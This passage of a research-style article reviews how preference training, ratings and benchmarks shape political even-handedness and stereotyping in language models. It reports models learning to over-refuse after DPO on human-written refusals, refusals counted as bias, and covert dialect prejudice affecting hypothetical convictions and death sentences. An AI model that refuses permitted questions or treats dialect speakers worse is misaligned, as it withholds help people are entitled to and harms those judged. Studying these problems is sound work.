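Rejecting only one side can also slant the Balanced answers, which contain both the employer's case and the worker's case. If every rejected answer argues For, the employer's case appears in both the chosen and rejected answers and roughly cancels, while the worker's case appears only in the chosen ones. Training then rewards the worker's case, so the model may learn to write "balanced" answers that discuss the worker's faith at length and with warmth but cover the employer's case for uniforms only briefly. Rejecting For and Against answers equally often removes this asymmetry.

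A model that already avoids partisan rants can still be unfair, so using only crude partisan answers as the rejected examples has limited value. A developer might also reject near misses, such as an answer that gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, or one that says "It depends on the workplace" and stops. But near misses resemble the chosen answer, which makes displacement more likely, so it makes sense to mix them with easier pairs.

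The prompts also need variety. If they are all polite and neutral, the model gets no training on messages from users who are angry about headscarves or angry at people who object to them. Some prompts should ask for the best case for a ban, and in those pairs For should be preferred to Balanced.

### Learning from 300 rated answers

Developers can also train for balance with ratings of single answers. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 questions and answers that four writers produced on 89 subjects that divide Americans, including abortion, dress codes and halal food in schools. The paper adapts its standard from Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which requires editors to describe disputes without engaging in them.

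The writers lived in Brazil, France and the United States, and included an atheist, a Catholic, a Jew and a Muslim, though all four were between 20 and 40. They criticised each other's drafts and dropped any answer that still wasn't approved after two rounds of revision. They also wrote deliberately biased answers, alternating between views they held and views they rejected. The biased answers took much less time to write, and the writers found them cathartic.

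Three to five people then scored each answer from 0 to 5. Answers that averaged at least 3 counted as neutral, and 172 of the 300 did so. One answer about lowering the American drinking age scored 2. It sounded calm but mentioned only the movement to lower the age and the lower limits in most other countries.

Hoffmann and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on the 132 best answers using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They trained a reward model to predict the ratings of all 300 answers, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher on the reward model. They used LoRA for both of these steps too, so they call the method parameter-efficient reinforcement learning (PE-RL).

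They tested it by asking each model ten templated questions about each of the 89 training subjects and 30 new ones. Gemini 1.5 rated whether each of a model's 1,190 answers was neutral, and other automatic raters checked for supporting details and oversimplification. For the results below, they also instructed every model in the prompt to answer from a neutral point of view.

| Method | Neutral, training subjects | Neutral, new subjects | Supporting details, new subjects | Oversimplified, new subjects |
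|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-RL after LoRA fine-tuning | 99.0% | 99.3% | 86.0% | 9.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning only | 96.9% | 97.7% | 66.0% | 31.3% |
| Ordinary RLHF after full SFT | 96.8% | 95.0% | 62.9% | 38.2% |
| Full SFT only | 94.9% | 92.3% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Best of 10 answers, by reward model | 87.1% | 86.3% | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| PE-RL without fine-tuning first | 83.6% | 84.3% | 49.3% | 19.0% |
| PaLM 2, untrained | 80.6% | 79.7% | 30.7% | 57.0% |

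PE-RL did as well on new subjects as on the training ones. The two methods that updated the whole model overfit to the training subjects. After ordinary RLHF, for instance, the model included supporting details in 84% of its answers on those subjects but only 63% on new ones. With so little data, training fewer parameters seems to have helped the model learn to give balanced answers more generally.

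Most of the neutrality came from the prompt and from imitating good answers. Untrained PaLM 2 was neutral only about 40% of the time without instructions in the prompt, and adding one paragraph of them doubled its score. Training it to imitate 132 good answers added most of the rest. Reinforcement learning then raised the overall figure from 97.1% to 99.1%, cutting failures from about 35 to 11. Gemini's labels disagreed with the human ones on 5% of the 300 rated answers, so a two-point difference between models deserves some caution.

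Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first also failed. It did worse than generating ten answers and keeping the one that the same reward model scored highest. The reward model's scores could evidently be used to find good answers, but training didn't make the language model produce them often.

The larger gains were in detail, but the raters who judged detail didn't check facts, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their models still invent things. In one of their examples, the PE-RL answer on gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party) includes the claim that the Supreme Court ruled the practice "not unconstitutional" in 2019. The Court actually held that federal courts can't decide such cases. More facts also don't necessarily make an answer fairer to both sides. This one gives each side half a sentence, while the fine-tuned model's answer gives each a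 full sentence.

Three of the ten templates asked for arguments on one side only, but the researchers counted a two-sided answer as correct. When a user who opposed online anonymity asked for arguments against it, PaLM 2 gave them before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model added arguments for anonymity that the user hadn't requested. A developer following OpenAI's rules would rate that answer lower.

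### Ratings compared with pairs

Hoffmann and colleagues print four answers on the drinking age, with scores of 0, 2, 4 and 4.33. If all four had responded to the same prompt, they would make six pairs, and DPO would initially give "4.33 beats 4" the same weight as "4.33 beats 0". It would also encourage the answer that scored 2 when it was paired with the one that scored 0, although both failed. The ratings show how far apart the answers are and which ones are good enough.

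They also let the researchers use unpaired answers. Each of the four drinking-age answers responded to a differently worded question, so they couldn't serve as DPO pairs without further writing.

Ratings work only if people use the scale in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues' raters trained on half the dataset first, and about three quarters of their scores fell within half a point of the average. With untrained crowds, differences in strictness can distort the scores, a problem that comparing two answers directly avoids. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't try DPO or a reward model trained on pairs, so their results show that ratings can work but don't establish whether they work better than comparisons.

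### Pairs that teach fluency instead of neutrality

DPO appears in *Par-ITA* (Maggini, Fomsgaard and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that rewrite partisan Italian news paragraphs in neutral language. The researchers began with 825 paragraphs, mostly about migration and climate change. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote a neutral version of each, and two annotators had to edit 68% of these versions.

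According to the abstract, DPO "effectively maximizes neutrality scores" in the smaller text-to-text models, but the full results don't support this. The table shows the neutrality score, from 0 to 1, that a trained classifier gave each model's output.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IT5-base | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| IT5-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| mT5-base | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| mT5-large | 0.67 | 0.57 |
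| FLAN-T5-base | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| BART-base | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| BART-large | 0.75 | 0.36 |

DPO raised neutrality in two models, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in five. The larger gain was in a model whose text had badly deteriorated, judging by how little it overlapped with the human-edited versions. Overlap increased in the other seven models.

The way the researchers built the pairs probably explains this. The chosen text was a neutral version that an annotator had edited or accepted. The rejected text was either a failed attempt or a copy of the chosen text that the researchers had damaged by shuffling, repeating, masking or deleting words, cutting it short, or inserting loaded adverbs such as "ovviamente" (obviously). Only the loaded adverbs make a text more partisan. A model trained on such pairs learns mainly to avoid broken Italian, which would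 bring its wording closer to the human versions without making it more neutral. For the religious-dress question, the equivalent mistake would be to pair a Balanced answer with a scrambled copy of itself.

Maggini and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge. It tended to label texts on COVID, immigration and climate change as partisan even when the human experts considered them neutral. On Qwen's rewritten paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the experts was 0.30 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.69 between the experts. When it later rated finished outputs from 1 to 5, it was too lenient and missed subtle bias that the experts penalised.

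A judge that reacts to the topic itself distorts ratings more than pairwise comparisons. If it takes a point off any answer that mentions headscarves, every rating on that subject is a point too low, but in a comparison between Balanced and For the two deductions cancel. They don't cancel when one of the answers avoids the subject, so this judge would favour Refusal.

### When an empty answer passes for a balanced one

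The neutrality classifier had a similar weakness. Apertus-70B, given only instructions, scored 0.99 for neutrality but 1.64 out of 5 from the human experts. It sometimes repeated the same neutral paragraph, and it removed most of the information from others. Gemma 3 27B scored 1.00 for neutrality and 3.96 from the experts, so neutral text could still be informative. A developer who optimises for neutrality alone can't tell these two models apart.

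Refusal is the extreme case, because an answer that declines to discuss religious dress contains no bias to detect. Preference training can make a model refuse too often, even when the developer wants refusals only for dangerous requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe this problem in a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. For unsafe requests, they first tried pairs with a human-written refusal as the chosen answer and the model's own reply as the rejected one. The model began to refuse too much and lost some of its other abilities. They then used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals and marked those as chosen, which avoided both problems.

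Their explanation is that the human-written refusals were very unlike anything the model would have written, so training had to change the model a lot to make them likely. The report gives no refusal rates for the two versions, and the requests were unsafe ones, not contested questions. Still, the same thing could happen with balanced answers. If experts write all the chosen answers and the model writes all the rejected ones, the model may learn the experts' style along with their balance, or instead of it.

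A developer could try something similar by instructing the model to answer neutrally, marking the best answers as chosen, and leaving the instruction out of the training prompts. PaLM 2's jump from 40% to 80% suggests that this would yield plenty of usable answers. Hoffmann and colleagues' success with human-written answers suggests that experts can also write them, provided the model first learns to imitate those answers in SFT.

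### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure balance

Anthropic trains Claude to be balanced using reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching written character traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several traits the company has used since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss abortion, gun control and similar subjects without taking sides. The company also puts instructions about even-handedness in Claude's system prompt and says they make a substantial difference.

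Its test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help on opposite sides of an issue, such as a persuasive essay for dress bans and another against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped equally well with both requests.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
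| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's own models didn't rank first in the test, and the grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements. But Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. The test also focuses mainly on American politics and single replies.

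This score mostly measures equal treatment of people who want opposite things, so a model can do well by writing two equally good one-sided essays. A separate measure recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 scored highest on it, at only 46%. Many prompts asked for one side, so low scores on this measure aren't necessarily a fault.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them only seemed helpful and neutral and hadn't done what the user asked.

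OpenAI tests single answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
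- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- declining a political question without good reason

Each answer gets a bias score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for the reasoning model o3, and says the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Counting refusals as bias is sensible because it stops a model from improving its score by refusing to answer.

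OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't explain what it changed in training to get the 30% reduction, so it's unclear whether preference pairs contributed.

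### Outside tests

Tests by outsiders have found much more slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which Americans judged how chatbots discussed contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted the result.

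In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Business Today reports the results for four of the chatbots, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the versions tested.

| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only |
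|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers 70% of the time. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, did so 50% of the time and gave very few right-only answers.

ChatGPT's 3% was a single answer, which implies that the test had about 30 questions. With so few, Claude's true rate of left-only answers to questions like these could be from about 27% to 61%, and Grok's from 25% to 58%, so the test can't show which of the two has the higher rate. The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

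Grok's results show why an average lean is a poor measure of balance. It took the left side only slightly more often than the right, so on average it looks close to the centre, but 73% of its answers gave only one side, compared with 43% of Claude's. Someone who asked Grok about religious dress would probably get an argument for one position, even if its answer to the next question took the other political side.

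### Why the results differ

The Post allowed only 30 words per answer, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. A model can give two sides in 22 words: "Supporters say employers may want a neutral image for customers. Opponents say bans force some workers to choose between faith and job." But a model that normally opens with its main point and then adds the other side may run out of room, so the limit probably increased the number of one-sided answers. It can't explain all of them, because Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time under the same limit.

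The scoring differed too. In OpenAI's test, an answer that leans slightly left gets a slightly higher score, and thousands of words of careful coverage can outweigh one loaded phrase. In the Post's test, a short answer with one mild left-leaning argument counts as left-only, just as a diatribe would. OpenAI tested GPT-5, while the Post tested GPT-5.5 eight months later.

Other tests require a model to pick a side. In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark asked chatbots to take positions on statements from Danish election questionnaires and placed the results on economic and social scales. The University of Copenhagen (2026) announced their conclusion under the headline *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. A model that gives balanced answers in conversation may still lean one way when it has to agree or disagree, so it could do well in Anthropic's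 test and badly in this one.

Two tests can reward opposite behaviour. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) also uses paired prompts from opposing sides, such as a request to explain why dress bans are right and another to explain why they are wrong. But it checks whether the model takes a consistent stance, using about 115,000 of these paired prompts.

| What the model does | Anthropic's test | VAL-Bench |
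|---|---|---|
| Argues each side equally well | Even-handed | Inconsistent, lowest score |
| Argues against bans both times | Not even-handed | Consistent, highest score |
| Refuses both times | Counted as refusals | Consistent, highest score |

Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 out of 100 on VAL-Bench and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19, which reverses their order in Anthropic's test. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66. It refused both prompts only 3% of the time, so refusals explain little of its lead. Gupta and colleagues count neutral stances as consistent, and a model that gives a Balanced answer to both prompts could do well in either test.

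If two developers used different ones of these tests to choose the winner in each preference pair, they would train different models, and both could advertise the result as unbiased.

### Equal approval as a definition

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that the best answer on a controversial topic is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. He calls this "maximum equal approval", and a survey can measure it.

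Suppose supporters and opponents of dress bans read three answers.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 80% | 76% | 78% |

Answer 1 has the highest average approval but leaves many opponents feeling misrepresented. Answer 2 is the only one with exactly equal approval, but both sides prefer answer 3. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which would favour answer 3, where approval on the less satisfied side reaches 76%. This aim seems better than strict equality, which would make both groups worse off.

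Developers can easily turn approval ratings from each side into preference pairs by marking as chosen the answer with the higher approval from its less satisfied side. The results depend heavily on the survey question. When asked which answer they prefer, many supporters of bans will pick For, and Balanced can lose the vote. When asked instead whether an answer represents their view fairly, they can approve of Balanced without giving up their own opinion.

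The developer still has to decide which groups count as sides. A French secularist and a shop owner who wants tidy uniforms both support dress bans, but might not recognise each other's arguments. An organised group could also withhold approval to get a more favourable answer, and people may approve of a false but flattering account of their position.

A model can change someone's mind and still be neutral. Stray's test is whether the model left out or distorted something to produce the change. A Balanced answer works as intended if it tells an employer about a legal requirement he hadn't known and he drops his plan for a ban. Stray cites an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which talking about politics with several language models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train this effect away by penalising every shift in opinion,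 but that would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

### False balance

The main objection to rewarding two-sided answers is that some questions don't have two good sides. The Decoder raises this objection to the Post's test, arguing that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. When the Post asked whether the United States should conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. That argument counted towards Gemini's 93%. Many readers would think the other five models gave the better answer, since international law forbids wars of conquest.

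The objection is strong for that question but applies to only some of the Post's findings. GPT-5.5 also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Science can inform these choices but can't settle them, and a model that gives only one side is choosing for the user. Popular support doesn't make the death penalty right, but a view that widely held is hard to dismiss as too marginal to mention.

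Wikipedia's policy requires editors to represent each view in proportion to its support among reliable sources, and gives Holocaust denial as an example of a view that must not appear on equal terms with the historical record. Stray calls maximum equal approval a quantitative version of this policy, but the two can conflict. If Holocaust deniers counted as a side, the rule would require an answer to win their approval as much as anyone else's. Stray can exclude this case because he limits the rule to controversial topics and presents it as a default for when we lack more specific knowledge. But someone must then decide which topics are controversial, and that decision can be as biased as the answers.

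Hoffmann and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding subjects with a scientific consensus and those that question some people's dignity or validity. Their list still includes vaccine mandates and teaching creationism in schools, because real disputes often combine a settled fact with an open question of policy. They also gave scientific, emotional and spiritual arguments equal weight, to help readers understand why people hold their views. That is appropriate when the question is what a headscarf means to the woman who wears it, but it would be a serious mistake when the question is whether vaccines work.

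The best reply to the charge of false balance is to separate the factual parts of a question from the disputes over values. An answer about vaccine mandates can state plainly that the vaccines work, then give the arguments for and against requiring them. An answer about religious dress can state what EU law allows employers to restrict, then give the arguments for and against such restrictions. This doesn't satisfy someone who thinks a dress ban violates a basic right, but it avoids presenting facts as matters of opinion.

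Preference pairs can teach a model to distinguish open disputes from questions with a settled answer only if the rejected answer in some pairs is two-sided. For example, when the question is whether EU law forbids every workplace ban, the rejected answer should present "yes" and "no" as rival opinions. If the balanced answer is preferred in every pair, the model may learn to give two sides to any question that sounds political. Hoffmann and colleagues trained and tested almost entirely on open disputes, so a model could score 99% in their evaluation and still treat settled questions as disputed.

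## Reducing stereotypes and slurs with preference pairs

Many questions about stereotypes have a right answer, so developers can pick the winner of a preference pair more easily than they can for questions about religious dress. Elle tested reward models on BBQ, a stereotype benchmark. Some of its questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", while others come with text that supplies the answer.

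Preference training has made models much better at answering prompts that name a group or contain a direct question about a stereotype. Models have done much worse on tests where the group is only implied, for example through dialect.

### Building debiasing pairs

In a debiasing pair, the rejected answer is stereotyped or abusive and the chosen one is respectful or neutral between groups. Allam (2024), in *BiasDPO*, built more than 1,100 such pairs on gender, race and religion. Allam wrote prompts likely to provoke prejudice and two completions for each, then expanded the set with GPT-4 and reviewed what it produced. Three of the pairs look like this in summary:

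| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in "he" or "she" for a nurse | It can't be determined | "She", since nurses are usually women |
| Describe a moral person | Honest, compassionate and respectful | Follows Christian values and goes to church |
| How should we reduce crime? | Through socioeconomic factors, community support and police reform | By concentrating on high-crime areas, which are often mostly Black or Latino |

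Unlike the nurse question, the crime question has no right answer. Someone can favour sending more police to high-crime areas without holding any view about race. The chosen answer drops the racial remark but also recommends a different policy, so training on this pair teaches the model a political stance as well. A cleaner pair would keep the policy fixed, with the chosen answer recommending patrols on the streets with the most reported crime and the rejected one recommending them in Black neighbourhoods. But answers that differ by only a few words are the kind that caused likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so a developer would have to check that the chosen answer's probability doesn't fall during training.

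In all three pairs, the rejected answer names a group and the chosen one doesn't. If most of a dataset follows this pattern, the model may learn to avoid mentioning groups, which is easier than learning to avoid stereotypes. It would then do badly on a question about why a headscarf matters to a Muslim employee. Developers can prevent this by including pairs in which the better answer discusses the group directly.

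### BiasDPO and GenderAlign

Allam trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model that had not been through RLHF, and compared several variants of the DPO loss. The best was identity preference optimisation (IPO). If h is the chosen answer's change in log-probability minus the rejected answer's, then

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO always rewards a larger h, while IPO sets a target for h and penalises overshooting it. At Allam's best setting, β = 0.01, the target is 50. A pair of 20-token answers would reach that target if each chosen token's log-probability rose by 1.25 on average and each rejected token's fell by the same amount.

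| Test | Better score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, all questions | Higher | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| BBQ, race | Higher | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| BBQ, religion | Higher | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Lower | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| BOLD, all prompts | Lower | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| BOLD, gender | Lower | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| BOLD, race | Lower | 0.0144 | 0.0164 |
| BOLD, religion | Lower | 0.0469 | 0.0613 |

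Allam writes that the trained model beat the original on all benchmarks. Its overall score did improve on BOLD, which measures toxicity in open-ended writing, but toxicity rose by 14% for race and 31% for religion. Both scores remain low, however, and Allam gives no margins of error. The gain on BBQ is probably somewhat overstated, because Allam also used BBQ to choose the loss and the value of β. Still, toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.17 to 0.11, which suggests that about a thousand pairs can usefully reduce a small model's toxicity.

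Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built *GenderAlign*, a dataset of about 8,000 preference pairs on gender bias. They had found that 293 of the 3,154 chosen answers on gender bias in HH-RLHF were biased. To build GenderAlign, they started with sexist sentences from two existing collections and passages from five books. GPT-3.5 turned each text into a question and wrote an unbiased reply, which became the chosen answer. The rejected answer came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, with no preference training.

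Three people checked the answers and judged 99.7% of the chosen ones free of gender bias, but they found bias in only 50.4% of the rejected ones. In the other half, the rejected answer was just lower in quality, so those pairs teach the model to write more like GPT-3.5, much as Olmo 3's strong-and-weak pairs teach it to write more like Qwen3 32B. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair needs only a clear difference in quality. That is true for general training, but it means the dataset teaches a model less about gender bias than its size suggests.

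The GenderAlign paper compared Llama 2 models trained with DPO on either the GenderAlign dataset or the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Human evaluators ranked three models' answers to 836 held-out questions, giving 3 points for the least biased answer and 1 for the most. At 7 billion parameters, the GenderAlign model averaged 2.51, the HH-RLHF model 1.91 and the model without preference training 1.58. The test questions came from the same process as the GenderAlign training questions, which gave that model an advantage.

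The BBQ results are less convincing. GenderAlign cut the smaller model's bias score on ambiguous questions from 2.2 to 0.3, where 0 means no lean either way. But the model answered only 30.7% of questions correctly, while guessing among three options would get about 33% right and also give a bias score near 0. The 13-billion-parameter model did a little better than chance, at 39.2%, and its bias score fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

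A smaller experiment suggests that it helps to cover many kinds of prejudice. Zhang and colleagues sorted biased answers into stereotypes, discriminatory language, sexism at work or in education, and bias against marginalised genders. HH-RLHF mostly contained discriminatory language, while GenderAlign was spread more evenly across the categories. When they drew 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF in GenderAlign's proportions rather than HH-RLHF's own, the smaller model's human ranking score rose from 0.81 to 1.30. Training on a dataset made up mainly of slurs may therefore do little to reduce politely worded assumptions.

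### Prejudice that dialect sets off

A model can learn to speak well of a group and still treat its members worse when the prompt doesn't name the group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with African American English (AAE), the dialect Mire and colleagues used to test reward models. They showed language models tweets in AAE, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English, then compared the probabilities of adjectives describing the writer. If "lazy" is more likely after the AAE tweets, the model associates the dialect with laziness, although nothing in the prompt mentions race. In one setting they used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard-English translations, and in another they used unrelated tweets in each variety.

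To see how human feedback changes a model's answers, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They also explicitly asked both models about African Americans. The favourability scores below range from −2 to 2.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly: top adjectives | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
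| Asked openly: favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown AAE: top adjectives | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Shown AAE: favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The journal version prints the first favourability score without its minus sign. Hofmann and colleagues' preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), has −0.221, which fits the reported test statistic better.)

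The gap between the models' open statements about African Americans and their covert associations with African American English (AAE) grew from about 0.9 to 2.1, because the open statements improved far more than the covert associations. Neither the strength nor the unfavourability of the covert stereotypes changed significantly, so the comparison doesn't establish Hofmann and colleagues' warning that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. With nine prompts per condition, the test could also have missed a modest improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on demonstrations as well as preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

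The associations carried over to hypothetical decisions. On average, the models convicted defendants of an unspecified crime 68.7% of the time when the defendant's statement was in AAE and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. They sentenced defendants already guilty of murder to death 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. These averages include models without preference training (GPT-2, RoBERTa and, for the death sentences, T5), so they measure the prejudice, not the effect of feedback on it.

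Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A developer could test this by prompting a model to assess two job applicants whose letters differ only in dialect, then training it on pairs in which the rejected answer rates one applicant as less intelligent.

### Models that pass the usual tests

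GPT-4 chose "not enough information" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, used this result to argue that the usual tests miss something. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. Their version gives a model a list of words and tells it to write one of two group labels beside each. The score is

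bias = share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second group's words that fit its stereotype − 1

Random assignment scores 0 on average, and a perfect match with the stereotype scores 1. In one run, GPT-4 put "black" beside all eight negative words and "white" beside all eight positive ones.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 Chat, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19. They also asked for decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 tended to recommend a white candidate for an executive job and a Black one for a secretarial job, and decisions about religion slightly favored Christians over Muslims and Jews. A comparable test for religious dress would describe two new employees, one wearing a headscarf, and ask which should work at the front desk and which in the stockroom.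 A model could send the woman in the headscarf to the stockroom every time and still give an excellent Balanced answer about whether employers should be allowed to ban headscarves.

Forced choices may exaggerate the problem, since a model with only a slight bias can assign every word the same way. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time with a yes-or-no question. They suggest that RLHF might strengthen relative biases because its labels are comparisons, but they didn't test this and had no base models for measuring the effect of preference training. They describe all eight models as trained with RLHF, although Alpaca-7B was trained only with SFT.

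They also report that a model's word associations predict its decisions, with the odds of a discriminatory decision rising about 2.7-fold for each one-point increase in the association score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced the second.

The same kind of test has since produced similar results in newer models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied it to medical topics and found an average bias of 0.38 over 12,000 runs. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47, ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. Race produced the largest bias, at 0.61. Qwen3-0.6B may have scored low only because it has a weak grasp of the words and so pairs them more randomly. These models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, in which the size of the effect may differ.

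### When "black" could be a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured how post-training changes these associations by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with a word such as "revolver". The implicit ones asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the chat version. On the implicit prompts, where 50% would be neutral, stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

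Sun and colleagues argue that the chat model does not represent the words as possibly referring to race, so they don't trigger the caution it learned in training. They tested this in the 8-billion-parameter versions by copying the internal state for "black" or "white" into a separate prompt that asked whether a word meant a race or a colour. The copied state raised the probability of "colour" relative to "race" by 0.188 in the chat version but left the two about level in the base version, with a difference of −0.022. Names such as DeShawn and Jake instead pushed the chat model strongly towards "race".

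This is good evidence that post-training changed how the model interprets the two words, but it is less clear whether post-training made the model more prejudiced. Revolvers are often black, and English has long used "black" for gloom and guilt, so a model could produce many of these pairings by treating the word as a colour. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is defensible if the concern is how readers will interpret the answer, but it makes the rise to 91.4% weak evidence about how the model treats Black people. When they used names instead, only 38.5% of the chat model's pairings disadvantaged Black people, which is below the neutral 50%.

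They then tried to make the 8-billion-parameter chat model more aware of race. Replacing its internal states for "black" and "white" with those from a prompt explicitly about race cut stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA worked better. For this, they wrote 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white gets an answer about racial groups.

| Layers trained | Stereotyped pairings | Agreement with explicit stereotypes | Biased answers on BBQ |
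|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% |
| Early | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Late | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% |

Training only the early layers did less damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. The model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 17.4% after training the late layers and 0.7% before any training.

These gains are larger than those of BiasDPO or GenderAlign, and they came from SFT on fewer than half as many examples as BiasDPO has pairs. But awareness of race may not fully explain them. Sun and colleagues print an example answer stating that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. A model trained on many such answers learns that discrimination is common as well as that "black" can refer to people. A control group of examples that used the words racially without mentioning discrimination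 would have separated these two effects. The example answer is also contestable, since people disagree about how far bias explains gaps at work.

### Transgender and non-binary people

Comparisons between a base model and a finished chat model combine the effects of SFT and preference training. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) separates these effects by testing 16 models at different training stages, in two Llama and two Pythia sizes. Some had gone through DPO straight from the base model and others after SFT. DPO used a β of 0.1 and preference data from HH-RLHF and two other general datasets, with no special effort to reduce prejudice about gender identity.

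They wrote 90,000 openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", combining 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of disclosing them. Each model continued each opening five times, and a classifier marked each continuation as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the person. The table gives the share of negative continuations for transgender and non-binary people minus the share for men and women, in percentage points.

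| Model | Base | SFT | DPO from base | SFT, then DPO |
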